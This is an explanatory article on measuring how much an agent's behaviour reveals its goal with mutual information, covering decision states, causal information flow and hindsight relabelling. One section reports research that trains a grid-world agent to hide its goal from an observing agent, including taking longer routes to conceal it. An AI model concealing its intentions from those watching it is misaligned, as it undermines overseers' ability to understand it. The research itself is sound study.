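# Mutual information between an agent's goal input and its behaviour

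## What does mutual information between a goal and behaviour measure?

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) introduced it to study messages sent through noisy channels. The same calculation applies to an artificial agent that receives its goal as part of its input, such as a robot arm given a target position or a language model given a written instruction. In this case, mutual information measures how much of the goal an observer could recover from the agent's behaviour.

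This measurement is useful because an agent can receive a goal and ignore it. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) point out in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* that giving a policy goals or instructions does not necessarily make it able to follow them.

### A policy with a goal input

In *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, for example, Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) trained an agent named Alice on a 5 × 5 grid. At the start of each episode (one run of the task), either the top-left or the top-right corner is randomly made the goal, with equal probability. Reaching the goal earns a reward of +1, reaching the other corner earns −1, and either one ends the episode. At each step Alice can move left, right, up or down, or stay put.

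Alice's next action a depends on the state s, which is the square Alice occupies, and on the current goal g. A goal-conditioned policy, written π(a | s, g), gives the probability of each action for every combination of state and goal. The capitals S, G and A denote the state, goal input and action as random variables. Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010) used the same set-up in *What do You Want to do Today?* and deliberately left open where the goal comes from. The mathematics is the same whether a master commands a dog or a hungry predator chooses its own prey.

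Someone who watches Alice without knowing the goal sees only the base policy, the action probabilities averaged over goals. Suppose Alice, in the middle of the grid, goes left whenever the goal is on the left and right whenever it is on the right. To the watcher, left and right seem equally likely beforehand, and a single step reveals the goal. Alice could also go up first under either goal, which takes no longer because both corners are at the top. Strouse and colleagues trained Alice both ways, with one version meant to reveal the goal and the other to hide it. Both versions reach the right corner, so success alone does not distinguish them.

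### From entropy to mutual information

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable:

H(G) = Σ p(g) log₂ (1 / p(g))

The sum runs over all possible goals. The entropy is 1 bit for Alice's two equally likely corners and 2 bits for four equally likely goals. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, explain the unit through the game of twenty questions. The smallest average number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine a variable's value is always between the variable's entropy, H, and H + 1. For a given set of goals, entropy is highest when all of them are equally likely, and it is zero when the goal never varies.

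Now let X be anything an observer can record about the behaviour. The conditional entropy H(G|X) is the uncertainty about the goal that remains, on average, after seeing X. Mutual information is the difference:

I(G;X) = H(G) − H(G|X)

I(G;X) is the average number of bits that an observer of X learns about the goal. It cannot exceed H(G), the observer's initial uncertainty about the goal, because the uncertainty left after seeing X cannot fall below zero.

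The idealised observer here knows the policy and how the goal is drawn, and makes perfect use of both. Strouse and colleagues introduce a second agent, Bob, who has to infer the goal by watching Alice, and note that a Bob with limited computing power may fail to decode everything her behaviour reveals about the goal. The mutual information is the upper limit on what Bob can learn. *Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (2018) describes a similar arrangement as a cooperative game, in which an imitator acts on a goal and a teacher assigns probabilities to the candidate goals after seeing only the final state.

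A second formula gives the same number by comparing probability distributions. It needs the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far a distribution P is from another distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* prove that this is never negative and is zero only when P and Q are equal. Mutual information is the average divergence between the behaviour under a particular goal and the behaviour with the goal unknown:

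I(G;X) = Σ p(g) D( p(x|g) ‖ p(x) )

If behaviour under each goal looks just like behaviour in general, every term is zero.

Alice's actions depend on position as well as on the goal, so a measure of goal dependence in actions has to hold the state fixed. Conditional mutual information does this. It takes the mutual information within each state and averages the results, with more weight on states that Alice visits more often:

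I(A;G|S) = Σ p(s) I(A;G|S=s)

Strouse and colleagues call this the action information, and Zhou and colleagues call it the action-goal mutual information. On a starting square in the middle of the grid, its value is 1 bit, all of H(G), for the Alice that goes straight left or right, and 0 for the Alice that goes up under both goals.

Once Alice has moved left, its position already suggests the left corner, so another step left tells an observer little more. The exact formula accounts for this by weighting goals within each state by p(g|s), their probability given that Alice is there. Strouse and colleagues instead build their base policy with the probabilities with which the goals were originally drawn. The two versions agree wherever the state gives no information about the goal. Elsewhere, their version can give a higher value than the exact formula, but never a lower one.

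### Four rooms

In a simpler case, the goal G is one of four rooms in a building, chosen at random with probability 1/4 each, so its entropy H(G) is 2 bits. The only recorded behaviour is the outcome O, the room the agent enters.

The first agent always enters the goal room, so an observer who sees the outcome knows the goal. H(G|O) is therefore 0, and the agent scores the full 2 bits.

The second agent always enters room 1, regardless of its goal input. It succeeds in 25% of episodes, because room 1 is the goal that often. An observer who sees it enter room 1 learns nothing about the goal, so the mutual information between its goal input and its behaviour is 0 bits.

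The third agent enters the goal room with probability 0.7 and each of the other rooms with probability 0.1. When it enters room 3, the observer should put 70% on room 3 and 10% on each other room. The uncertainty left over is

H(G|O) = 0.7 log₂(1/0.7) + 3 × 0.1 log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 1.357 bits

and the score is 2 − 1.357, or about 0.64 bits. The divergence formula agrees. Averaged over goals, each room turns up a quarter of the time, so every goal contributes 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.25) + 0.3 log₂(0.1/0.25), which is 1.04 − 0.40.

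That score, less than a third of the available bits, may look harsh for an agent that is right 70% of the time. It is low because mutual information measures how much the agent's behaviour reduces an observer's uncertainty about the goal, not how often the agent succeeds. An observer who sees which room this agent enters is still quite uncertain, because the goal could be any of the three other rooms. If the agent's errors always took it to the next room along (with room 1 following room 4), its success rate would still be 70%, but the observer would have only two rooms to choose between, and the score would rise to about 1.12 bits.

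A large drop in information can also come with only a small drop in performance. Van Dijk and colleagues computed policies for a grid world of six rooms, trading off expected reward against action information. An agent could get close to 90% of the maximum expected reward with as little as half the information that the optimal policy used.

### Four properties

I(G;X) is zero exactly when G and X are independent, meaning that the probabilities of the behaviour are the same under every goal. This is true of the agent that always enters room 1, and it would be true of one that picked a room by rolling a die. In either case, watching the agent doesn't help an observer guess its goal. A correlation coefficient, by contrast, can be zero even when the variables depend on each other. Correlation also needs numbers, while mutual information works for names such as room labels or, in the example from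 the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, apples and oranges.

Anything an observer computes from the behaviour, without further access to the goal, carries at most as much information about the goal as the behaviour itself. This is called the data-processing inequality. Suppose rooms 1 and 2 form the north wing, rooms 3 and 4 form the south wing, and the observer records only the wing, W. For the agent that always enters the goal room, the mutual information drops from 2 bits to 1. The 70% agent enters the correct wing with probability 0.8, and its mutual information drops from 0.64 bits to about 0.28.

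Even a crude record of behaviour is useful, because the information it carries about the goal is a lower bound on the information the full behaviour carries. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) uses this to prove that the mutual information, in nats (about 1.44 bits each), is at least twice the variance, across goals, of the probability that the action falls in a chosen set. The proof replaces the full action with a yes-or-no record of whether it fell in that set. For example, an agent on some square might go left with probability 0.9 under one goal and 0.1 under another, equally likely goal. The variance is 0.16, so the lower bound is 0.32 nats, or 0.46 bits. If the agent's only other move is right, the true value is 0.53 bits.

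**Mutual information is symmetric.** Observing the behaviour reduces uncertainty about the goal by as much as knowing the goal reduces uncertainty about the behaviour, so I(G;X) = I(X;G). This holds even when the two variables have different entropies. In the wing example, the wing record reduces uncertainty about the goal from 2 bits to 1.72, and knowing the goal reduces uncertainty about the wing from 1 bit to 0.72. Both reductions are 0.28 bits. Symmetry also means that I(G;X) cannot exceed H(X), just as it cannot exceed H(G). If an agent has only two possible outcomes, the mutual information is therefore at most 1 bit, however many goals the agent receives. Because the measure is symmetric, it cannot by itself show that the goal caused the behaviour.

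**One-to-one relabelling does not change mutual information.** Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) state this alongside the data-processing inequality in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*. It follows from that inequality because a one-to-one relabelling can be undone, so it neither adds nor loses information. The 70% agent still scores 0.64 bits if the rooms are called red, blue, green and yellow, or if the goal input is written in Danish. The formula does not depend on which outcome is right for which goal, so a high score does not establish that an agent pursues its goal.

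### The draw is part of the measurement

The mutual information between an agent's goal and its behaviour depends on the goal distribution p(g) as well as on the agent. Whoever sets the goals determines p(g). Polyanskiy and Wu treat mutual information as a function of the input distribution and the channel that turns inputs into outputs. Here the channel is the agent together with its environment.

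Suppose the draw now makes room 1 the goal 85% of the time and each other room 5% of the time. H(G) falls from 2 bits to about 0.85, although none of the three agents has changed.

| Agent | Success, equal draw | Bits, equal draw | Success, skewed draw | Bits, skewed draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always enters the goal room | 100% | 2 | 100% | 0.85 |
| Always enters room 1 | 25% | 0 | 85% | 0 |
| Enters the goal room with probability 0.7 | 70% | 0.64 | 70% | 0.23 |

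The agent that ignores its goal input now succeeds more often than the one that uses it imperfectly, and still scores zero.

The skewed draw also shows that mutual information is an average over the agent's possible actions. The observer starts out fairly sure that the goal is room 1. Seeing the 70% agent walk into room 2 makes the observer less certain, and the entropy over goals rises from 0.85 bits to 1.27. Sightings in room 1 lower the entropy and are common enough that the observer still gains 0.23 bits on average. Room 1 remains the best single guess whatever the agent does, so the observer learns something about the goal without ever changing that guess.

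The mutual information also depends on the building. If the goals are again drawn with equal probability but rooms 3 and 4 are locked, the otherwise perfect agent gets stuck in the corridor whenever either of those rooms is the goal. An observer who finds it there cannot tell which of the two goals it was given, so the mutual information drops from 2 bits to 1.5, even though the policy is the same.

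One way to remove the dependence on the draw is to take the largest value that any draw could give, called the capacity of the channel. For the 70% agent in the original building, the equal draw already achieves this, so 0.64 bits is the most that agent could score on those four goals. More often, researchers choose the goal distribution by hand. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) points out a problem with doing this in training methods that aim to maximise empowerment, the capacity of the channel from an agent's skills to the states they lead to. If the chosen goals cover much less ground than the agent can reach, it learns fewer skills than it could, and if they cover much more, it learns redundant ones. A finished agent's score is also hard to interpret without knowing the goal distribution, because 1 bit could come from a perfect agent tested on two equally likely goals or from a poor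 one tested on a thousand.

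## Should dependence be measured in actions, states or outcomes?

An agent's score also depends on what the observer records. Action information, I(A;G|S), uses single actions and assumes that the observer can see the current state. State information, I(S;G), uses only the states the agent visits. Outcome information, I(O;G), uses the final result of the episode, such as the room the agent ends up in. Sequence information, I(E;G), uses every state and action in the episode, E. The same agent can score near zero on one of these measures and the maximum on another.

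### A corridor with one decision

Suppose a corridor leads to a junction, with one room on the left and one on the right. The two rooms are equally likely to be the goal, so H(G) is 1 bit. The agent takes nine steps forward to reach the junction and enters the goal room on its tenth.

For the first nine steps the agent acts the same way under both goals, so the action information is zero and an observer could not tell which goal it has. At the junction the action information is 1 bit, so the average over the ten steps is 0.1 bits. The outcome information is 1 bit, the maximum, because the agent always ends up in the goal room.

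To estimate state information, Strouse and colleagues count how often the agent visits each state under each goal, across all steps of all episodes. If the observer records the square the agent reaches after each step, one square in ten reveals the goal, and the state information is 0.1 bits. If the agent then has to wait in the room for another 90 steps, it makes no further choices, but 91 of the 100 recorded squares now reveal the goal, and the state information rises to 0.91 bits. The average action information falls to 0.01 bits, because an observer who can see that the agent is in the left room learns nothing more from seeing it wait there.

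An agent's actions can also depend on the goal when its states and outcomes do not. Suppose a second agent can move forward by walking or hopping, with the same effect. It walks up the corridor when the goal is on the left, hops when the goal is on the right, and enters the left room in both cases. Its action information is 1 bit at each of the nine corridor steps, but its state and outcome information are zero because it visits the same squares under both goals.

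| Agent | Action information (average per step) | State information | Outcome information | Sequence information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the junction, then enters the goal room | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does the same, then waits there for 90 steps | 0.01 | 0.91 | 1 | 1 |
| Walks or hops depending on the goal, then always enters the left room | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The appropriate measure depends on the question. Outcome information is the natural choice for studying what the agent brings about. Action information shows where in the episode the goal input makes a difference.

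### Adding up the steps

The hopping agent has 1 bit of action information at each of nine steps, which adds up to 9 bits, although there is only 1 bit to know about the goal. The other 8 bits are repeats. The chain rule for mutual information adds up several observations without counting anything twice:

I(G; X₁, X₂) = I(G; X₁) + I(G; X₂ | X₁)

The last term is what X₂ adds for an observer who has already seen X₁. Applied to a whole episode, one step at a time, the rule gives

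I(G;E) = Σₜ I(G; Aₜ | Eₜ)

where Eₜ is everything that has happened up to step t, including the current state. The states have no terms of their own, as long as the starting state is independent of the goal and the environment responds to actions in the same way under every goal. An observer who has seen a state and an action then learns nothing more about the goal from the state that follows. For the hopping agent the first term is 1 bit and the rest are zero. For the agent that enters the goal room, only the tenth term is above zero.

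These terms differ from action information in what the observer remembers. Action information assumes an observer who sees the current state and has forgotten the past. Under a policy π(a | s, g), the past is no help in predicting the next action once the state and the goal are known. It can help an observer who doesn't know the goal, and that leaves less for the goal to explain. In symbols, H(Aₜ|Eₜ,G) = H(Aₜ|Sₜ,G), while H(Aₜ|Eₜ) is at most H(Aₜ|Sₜ). So no term in the chain is larger than the action information at that step, and

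I(O;G) ≤ I(E;G) ≤ Σₜ I(Aₜ;G|Sₜ)

The first inequality is the data-processing inequality, since the outcome is part of the episode. Together, the two inequalities mean that an agent with 1 bit of outcome information must have at least 1 bit of action information in total, whether it comes at one step or is spread over many. If the action information is zero at every step, the outcome cannot depend on the goal input.

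### How little goal information an agent needs

Van Dijk and colleagues treat action information as a cost. They start from the idea that organisms economise on information because processing it takes energy. A resting blowfly's retina accounts for about 10% of the fly's energy use, and the human brain for about 20% of a person's. An animal or robot acting on a goal has to keep some information about that goal available, and they wanted to know how little would do. They call this minimum the relevant goal information. To find it, they look for the policy that minimises

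I(G;A|S) − β E[U]

Here E[U] is the expected utility, the agent's expected future reward, and β sets the weight of reward relative to information. A low β favours policies that use little goal information. As β grows, the solution approaches a policy that earns the maximum reward and uses no more goal information than that requires.

In their six-room grid world, the goal is equally likely to be any empty square in the rooms. The agent moves north, east, south or west, and a move into a wall has no effect. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and each step of delay cuts that reward by 10%. By varying β, they traced how much reward an agent can expect for each amount of goal information. Reward keeps rising with information, but an agent can earn about nine-tenths of the best policy's reward with half of that policy's information.

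They also mapped action information square by square for the best policy, and it tends to be higher in the centre of the world than in remote squares. The goal could be in any direction from a central square, so the agent needs its goal input to choose. From a remote square, nearly all the goals lie the same way, so the agent can go that way by default and needs its goal input only for the exceptions. Choosing correctly would take 2 bits if all four directions were equally likely to be right, but only 0.47 bits if one direction were right 90% of the time and another 10%.

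Walls also lower the action information, because they leave fewer useful actions. In a doorway only two moves are useful, so the action information there is often lower than on neighbouring squares. It peaks locally in front of doorways, sometimes several squares away, and especially where the routes to different doorways cross.

*Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour* (Van Dijk, 2013) describes another grid of rooms, where identifying the goal takes 9.4 bits, equivalent to 650 to 700 equally likely squares. An optimal policy uses an average of 1.06 bits of goal information per step, and no step could use more than 2 bits because there are only four possible actions. Since the agent reaches every goal, its outcome information is 9.4 bits, almost nine times its average action information per step.

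An agent can usually reach a goal by several equally short routes. A policy that minimises action information picks actions that also suit other goals, so the agent travels along preferred lanes in line with the doorways. Van Dijk calls this ritualised behaviour. A policy that chose evenly among the optimal actions did not produce this pattern.

Van Dijk also looked at which parts of the goal matter for choosing actions, by sorting the goal squares into a limited number of groups that kept as much of this information as possible. In a six-room world with six groups, the groups closely matched the rooms. This suggests that an agent can choose its actions for much of a journey knowing little more than which room the goal is in.

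Van Dijk found that, among policies that earn less than the maximum reward, an agent with more precise information about its location could reach the same performance with less information about its goal. Two agents that perform equally well can therefore have different action information.

### Subgoals and decision states

Two squares can have the same action information even though the agent needs to know different things about the goal in each. An agent walking towards a doorway needs to know only that the goal is somewhere beyond it. Once inside the next room, it needs to know where in the room the goal is. Van Dijk and colleagues compare this to a bee, which has to choose a patch of flowers before choosing which flower to visit.

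To find these transitions, they measured how much of the goal information at a square was new, given the actions that had led there. This is close to a single term of the chain rule, but they conditioned on past actions and the current state, without earlier states. They averaged over sequences of up to five steps. Two of the squares with the highest action information had almost equal totals, but the one in front of a doorway required much more new information. The largest transitions were at doorways and corners.

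Van Dijk later added a measure of old goal information that the agent no longer needs. Around doorways, the amounts of old information to drop and new information to take up are both high, since the agent is switching from one part of the goal to another. Where the routes to different doorways cross, the agent needs new information but has nothing to drop.

Van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Grounding subgoals in information transitions*, used these transition states as subgoals. They automatically built a hierarchical policy from these subgoals, made up of options, which are smaller policies that each run until a stopping condition is met. The usual approach at the time was to look for subgoals in the layout of the environment, for example at bottlenecks that many routes pass through.

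Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, brought the idea to neural networks. They trained agents to maximise

E[r] − β I(A;G|S)

where r is the reward and β is positive, so that the agent pays a price whenever its actions depend on the goal. The penalty pulls the agent towards its base policy, which they call the default policy, unless departing from it earns enough extra reward. They call the states where it does depart decision states. In a T-shaped maze with a goal at each end of the bar, every square counts as a bottleneck under some earlier definitions, but they count only the junction as a decision state.

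Their network has an encoder, which turns the state and the goal into an internal message Z, and a decoder, which chooses the action from the state and Z. The goal can reach the action only through Z, so I(A;G|S) is no larger than I(Z;G|S), by the data-processing inequality. In practice, they penalise an upper bound on I(Z;G|S). A small value of this bound guarantees that the action carries little information about the goal given the state, but a large value does not guarantee that it carries much, because the decoder may make little use of Z.

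In one task, the agent starts in the middle of nine connected rooms and has to find an object in one of the outer rooms. Goyal and colleagues trained agents in small rooms and tested them in larger ones. The penalised agent succeeded 81% of the time in medium-sized rooms and 61% in the largest, compared with 56% and 36% for an ordinary goal-conditioned agent. The InfoBot network without the penalty succeeded only 44% and 24% of the time, so the improvement did not come from the architecture. The method also did well when the goal was a written instruction, such as to reach the northernmost house. On new maps and instructions that referred to nearby objects, its normalised reward was 0.89, compared with 0.57 for a standard goal-conditioned method.

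Another of their results is weaker evidence about goal use. After training on two-room mazes, the penalised agent solved mazes of ten small rooms almost every time, while the ordinary agent solved fewer than half. But the penalised agent had learned to follow the walls. In a chain of rooms with the goal in the last one, wall-following can lead to the goal with hardly any use of the goal input. Its success shows that it learned a good habit, but not how much it relied on its goal.

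Goyal and colleagues then used decision states to guide exploration. They froze the trained encoder and gave a new agent a bonus for visiting states where the encoder's message depended strongly on the goal. The bonus shrank with repeated visits. In three-room mazes, this method had a 90% success rate, against 95% for each of two standard exploration methods. In five-room mazes it reached 85%, while one of the standard methods fell to 54% and the other to zero. They tried five penalty weights for their own method and reported the best, which may bias the comparison in its favour. *IR-VIC* (2019) later found subgoals without any external goals or rewards in training, and reports performance on later tasks comparable to or better than that of goal-based subgoals.

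### Revealing and hiding a goal

With the opposite sign, the same term rewards an agent for making its goal obvious. Strouse and colleagues trained Alice, the agent on the 5 × 5 grid with a possible goal in each top corner, to maximise

E[r] + β I

where I is either the action information or the state information. A positive β encourages Alice to reveal the goal and a negative β encourages Alice to hide it. Alice trains alone, without ever meeting Bob, the observer, and without a model of how Bob thinks.

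The choice between the two measures depends partly on what Bob can see. Action information assumes that Bob sees Alice's actions, which may be unrealistic if, for example, the actions are the torques a robot applies to its joints. State information assumes only that Bob sees Alice's positions, but Alice then has to track how often it visits each state under each goal.

*Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (2020) considers an observer who sees the actions but not the state. The relevant measure is I(A;G), which can be far lower than I(A;G|S). Suppose a robot starts out facing north or south at random and has to turn towards a goal in the east or the west. A left turn points it west if it started facing north, and east if it started facing south. Someone who sees only the first turn therefore learns nothing about the goal, unless they also know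 which way the robot was facing, in which case the turn reveals it.

With action information as the measure and β at 0.025, Alice mostly moved sideways from the start, so the first move revealed the goal. With β at −0.025, Alice went up for as long as possible before turning. With β at zero, Alice mixed the two styles, and the mix depended on chance events in training. Using state information instead produced similar policies, because each move on this grid has a fixed result and different actions lead to different squares.

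Hiding can only delay when Bob learns the goal. Suppose every episode starts in the central square, four steps from either goal. Both versions of Alice reach the correct corner, so both have 1 bit of outcome information and 1 bit of sequence information. Their exact action information, summed over the steps, is also 1 bit. The revealing Alice gives away this bit at the first step and the hiding Alice at the third. After that, Bob can already tell the goal from Alice's position.

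Training separates the revealing Alice from the hiding Alice because the base policy that Strouse and colleagues use ignores whatever Alice's position has already revealed. If the revealing Alice would choose a different action under the other goal on every square of its route, it scores 1 bit at each step, for a total of 4. The hiding Alice scores 1 bit at each of its last two steps, for a total of 2. This scoring rewards Alice for signalling early and for repeating the signal. A conference reviewer noticed a related looseness in their paper, which defines the measure for a single step while the training procedure uses a sum over future steps.

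Strouse and colleagues tested whether this mattered to an observer by freezing Alice's policy and training Bob to reach the same goal, with Alice's positions and actions as clues. They trained five Alices of each kind and ten Bobs for each Alice, and kept the best of the ten. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice had learned to hide it than when she had learned to reveal it. Badly trained observers are unlikely to explain the delay, since only the best Bobs were kept. When Alice was trained with β at zero, Bob's time fell in between, closer to his time with the revealing Alices.

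Hiding the goal doesn't disadvantage Alice on the grid, but in a second game it requires a longer route. Either of two doors may be the goal, and Alice needs a key to get in. Alice can pick up a key that fits only the right door, or go further for a master key that opens both. Bob has a shorter way to the doors, so if Alice reveals the goal at once, Bob gets there first.

When Strouse and colleagues trained Alice to reveal the goal, or trained it with no information term, it always took the short route, and Bob won or tied in nearly every episode. Alice learned to fetch the master key in about half of the runs that trained it to hide the goal. Against those Alices, Bob won or tied much less than half the time.

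Both games are very small, and their layouts make it possible for Alice to hide its goal. The reviewers of the paper by Strouse and colleagues also raised this. One pointed out that if the two goals were close together and in line with the starting point, Alice might be unable to reveal which one it was heading for until it was almost there. Its action information would then be low for most of the episode even if it were trying to show its goal.

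### Why a low score does not mean the agent ignores its goal

An agent that ignores its goal input has zero action information, but an agent that reaches every goal can also come close to zero, partly because different goals often call for the same action. Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2022), in *A space of goals*, compare this to following a compass, where a traveller who keeps heading north may reach several destinations by the best route without making further decisions. If different goals call for the same action at most steps in a test, the average action information will be low even if the agent follows its goal faithfully at the remaining steps.

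The agent may also be economical with information about its goal. When several actions are about equally good, it can choose the one that suits the most goals and leave goal-specific choices until later. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that this helps if the goal changes halfway, because the steps taken so far are more likely to suit the new goal. Archer and colleagues note that such an agent may even accept a longer route if it is simpler to follow.

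Low action information may mean that an agent is economising on information about its goal or that it is hiding the goal, and van Dijk and colleagues interpret the same policies both ways. The training objective doesn't settle which it is, because the same formula can serve either purpose. Goyal and colleagues penalise action information so that their agents will cope better with new mazes, while Strouse and colleagues penalise it so that the goal of their agent, Alice, will be harder to infer.

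Outcome information helps tell all of these agents apart from one that ignores its goal. In an episode of 1,000 steps, one bit of outcome information requires an average of only 0.001 bits of action information per step, which would be easy to mistake for zero. Measuring action information at the states where the goals call for different actions also helps. At the junction in the corridor, it is 1 bit for the agent that follows its goal input and zero for the agent that ignores it.

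## When does the measure show that the goal causes the behaviour?

Mutual information is symmetric, so a high score could also arise because the behaviour produced the goal, or because something else produced both. Ay and Polani (2006) warn in *Information Flows in Causal Networks* that parts of a system can share information because of a common past, even if no information passed between them. To tell whether the goal input causes the behaviour, we need to know where the goals came from.

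### Two traps in recorded data

Suppose half the scenes in a robot's log show a cup on the left side of a table, and the other half show a sponge on the right side. The person in charge always asks for the object on the table, but the robot ignores the instruction and reaches for whatever it sees. Across the log, I(A;G) is 1 bit, the maximum, even though the instructions have no effect. The scene is a confounder because it causes both the instruction and the action. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, use this structure to show that mutual information does not, in general, measure causal strength.

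Holding the scene fixed removes the false positive. Each scene comes with only one instruction, so the scene determines the instruction and I(A;G|S) is zero. But a robot that obeys the instruction, and would reach left when asked for a cup even if the table held a sponge, also scores zero on this log. Janzing and colleagues point out that conditional mutual information is zero whenever one cause is a copy of another, however strong its influence. This is nearly the case in some real robot datasets, where the scene almost determines the instruction. Conditioning also corrects only for variables the log records. If the person giving the instructions also steers the robot by remote control, that person's intention shapes both the instruction and the behaviour, and it may be missing from the recorded state.

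Hindsight relabelling can also make the measure misleading. It means training on past behaviour as if a state the agent later reached had been its goal. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) explains that this is a legitimate way to train because the goal doesn't affect how the environment responds to actions, so a record made under one goal is still valid under another. If an agent fails to reach one place, the record can be reused as a successful attempt to reach the place where it ended up.

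In relabelled data, the action helps to produce the "goal". Suppose an agent with no goal input walks along a line, flipping a fair coin at each step to choose left or right. If the square it reaches one step later is relabelled as its goal, the mutual information between action and goal is 1 bit. This falls to 0.5 bits for the square two steps later and 0.31 bits for the square three steps later. The action and the goal are statistically dependent even though the agent cannot respond to a goal. Zhou and colleagues prove that the mutual information never rises as the relabelled goal is taken from further ahead, provided that the agent that produced the data chose its actions from the current state alone. Their proof treats the data as a chain that starts with the action and ends with the goal.

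Other researchers use the same dependence to study the effects of actions. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) describes a method that starts from the probability that an agent took a certain action, given the outcome that followed. The method gives more credit to actions that were instrumental in producing the outcome.

*Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) contrasts relabelled data with a policy in use, where the goal comes first and the states and actions follow from it. A policy trained on relabelled data receives its goal in advance, so its actions can depend causally on the goal. Testing what the policy learned requires running it on goals chosen beforehand, because the mutual information measured on the dataset describes only what there was to learn.

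### Drawing the goals at random

Suppose an experimenter draws each goal with a random number generator before the episode starts, and the draw depends on nothing else. Then the behaviour can't have influenced the goal, and the two can't share a common cause, so any dependence between them must come from the goal's effect on the behaviour. Shannon's original setting is like this, and *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) notes that mutual information has a causal interpretation there that it loses in more general networks.

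Even when goals are drawn at random, discarding episodes afterwards can give a positive score to an agent that ignores its goal. An agent that picks one of the four rooms by rolling a die scores zero across all episodes. But if the experimenter discards the failed episodes, as people often do when they assemble training data, the goal matches the room in every remaining episode, and the agent scores 2 bits.

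Another problem arises when the goal changes during the episode in response to the behaviour, as when a person watches a robot and revises its instructions. *Directed Information* (2026) splits the mutual information between a sequence of inputs (here, goals) and a sequence of outputs (behaviour) into a part that runs from inputs to outputs and a part that runs back. The second part equals the average difference between observing an input and setting it by hand.

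### Replacing observation with intervention

Ay and Polani built a measure based on setting variables directly. They compare it to tracing a river's course by adding a dye that the water does not normally contain and seeing where it appears. In an agent, randomness from outside serves as the dye.

The notation do(g), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets the goal to g regardless of what would normally have determined it, and leaves the rest of the system alone. The information flow from goal to behaviour is

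I(G→X) = Σ p(g) D( p(x|do(g)) ‖ Σ p(g′) p(x|do(g′)) )

Information flow is the divergence formula for mutual information with "the goal was g" replaced by "someone set the goal to g". On the robot's log, the obedient robot and the robot that ignores its instructions have the same mutual information. The obedient robot has an information flow of 1 bit, while the other has a flow of zero because changing the instruction doesn't change its behaviour.

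When the experimenter draws the goals at random, the distribution of behaviour for a given goal is the same whether that goal is observed or set, so the information flow equals the mutual information. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020) proves a similar equality for its own causal diagram, using one of Pearl's rules for when observation can replace intervention.

Information flow has a direction. Changing the coin-flipping walker's relabelled goal after it has acted doesn't alter any action, so no information flows from goal to action. However, 1 bit flows from the action to the square the walker occupies one step later.

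Passive recording, however extensive, cannot always replace intervention. Ay and Polani describe two processes that each alternate between 0 and 1 and are always in opposite states. In one version, each process copies the other's last state. In another, each ignores the other and flips its own last state. Both versions produce identical recordings, but with a process's own past held fixed, the information flow from the other process is 1 bit in the first version and zero in the second.

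However, information flow does not obey a chain rule, as *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* notes, so the flows at successive steps need not add up to the flow for an episode. Information flow can also miss an influence that changes direction with the context. The robot that starts out facing north or south at random still turns left and right equally often when its goal is set to "east", so the overall flow is zero. Janzing and colleagues raise this objection with an equivalent logic gate. Fixing the state as well as the goal solves this problem.

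### Two questions about the same state

Drawing the goal at random at the start of an episode makes the first action easy to interpret. Later states depend partly on the goal, so the question of how much an action depends on the goal at that point has two meanings.

How much an agent's action depends on its goal in a given state can be measured in two ways. I(A;G|S=s) weights each goal by p(g|s), the probability that an agent in this state has that goal. The second measure uses the original distribution, p(g), as if someone stopped the agent in this state and redrew its goal. In the corridor with a room on either side of the junction, only the left-hand goal leads the agent to turn left, so I(A;G|S=s) is zero just after that turn. If redrawing the goal then makes the agent turn round half the time, the second measure is 1 bit. If the agent carries on regardless of the new goal, the second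 measure is also zero. Recordings of ordinary episodes can't distinguish these two agents.

Strouse and colleagues and Goyal and colleagues both use a formula that mixes the two weightings, because the goals on each square occur with probabilities p(g|s) while the base policy π₀ weights them by p(g). Both papers equate the average divergence from π₀ with I(A;G|S), but at each state it is

Σ p(g|s) D( π(·|s,g) ‖ π₀(·|s) ) = I(A;G|S=s) + D( p(·|s) ‖ π₀(·|s) )

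Here p(a|s) is the mixture of actions that an observer would actually see in that state, with goals weighted by p(g|s). Multiplying and dividing the ratio inside the logarithm by p(a|s) splits the sum into the two terms on the right. The extra term is the amount by which this formula exceeds the exact one, and it arises because the state already contains information about the goal.

Suppose a left-hand goal and a right-hand goal are equally likely at the start, but 90% of the agent's visits to a certain square happen under the left-hand goal. On that square, the agent always goes left under the left-hand goal, and goes left or right equally often under the right-hand goal. The base policy goes left 75% of the time there, but an observer watching the square sees the agent go left 95% of the time.

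| Quantity on this square | Weights on the goals | Compared with | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(A;G\|S=s) | 0.9 and 0.1 | What the observer sees | 0.186 |
| Dependence when the goal is redrawn | 0.5 and 0.5 | Base policy | 0.311 |
| Average divergence from the base policy | 0.9 and 0.1 | Base policy | 0.394 |

The extra term is 0.208 bits, more than half of the last figure. The redrawn dependence exceeds I(A;G|S=s) here, but it can be smaller with other goal distributions.

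The mixed formula also has a meaning of its own. Janzing and colleagues prove the same identity as a theorem and propose its left-hand side, averaged over states, as a measure of causal strength. They picture each causal influence as a wire. An attacker cuts the wire and feeds the loose end random values drawn from the usual overall distribution, and the strength of the influence is how far this changes the behaviour of the whole system. In their example, older people request a vaccine more often than others do, but it often fails in them. Cutting the wire corresponds to handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of people's age or wishes.

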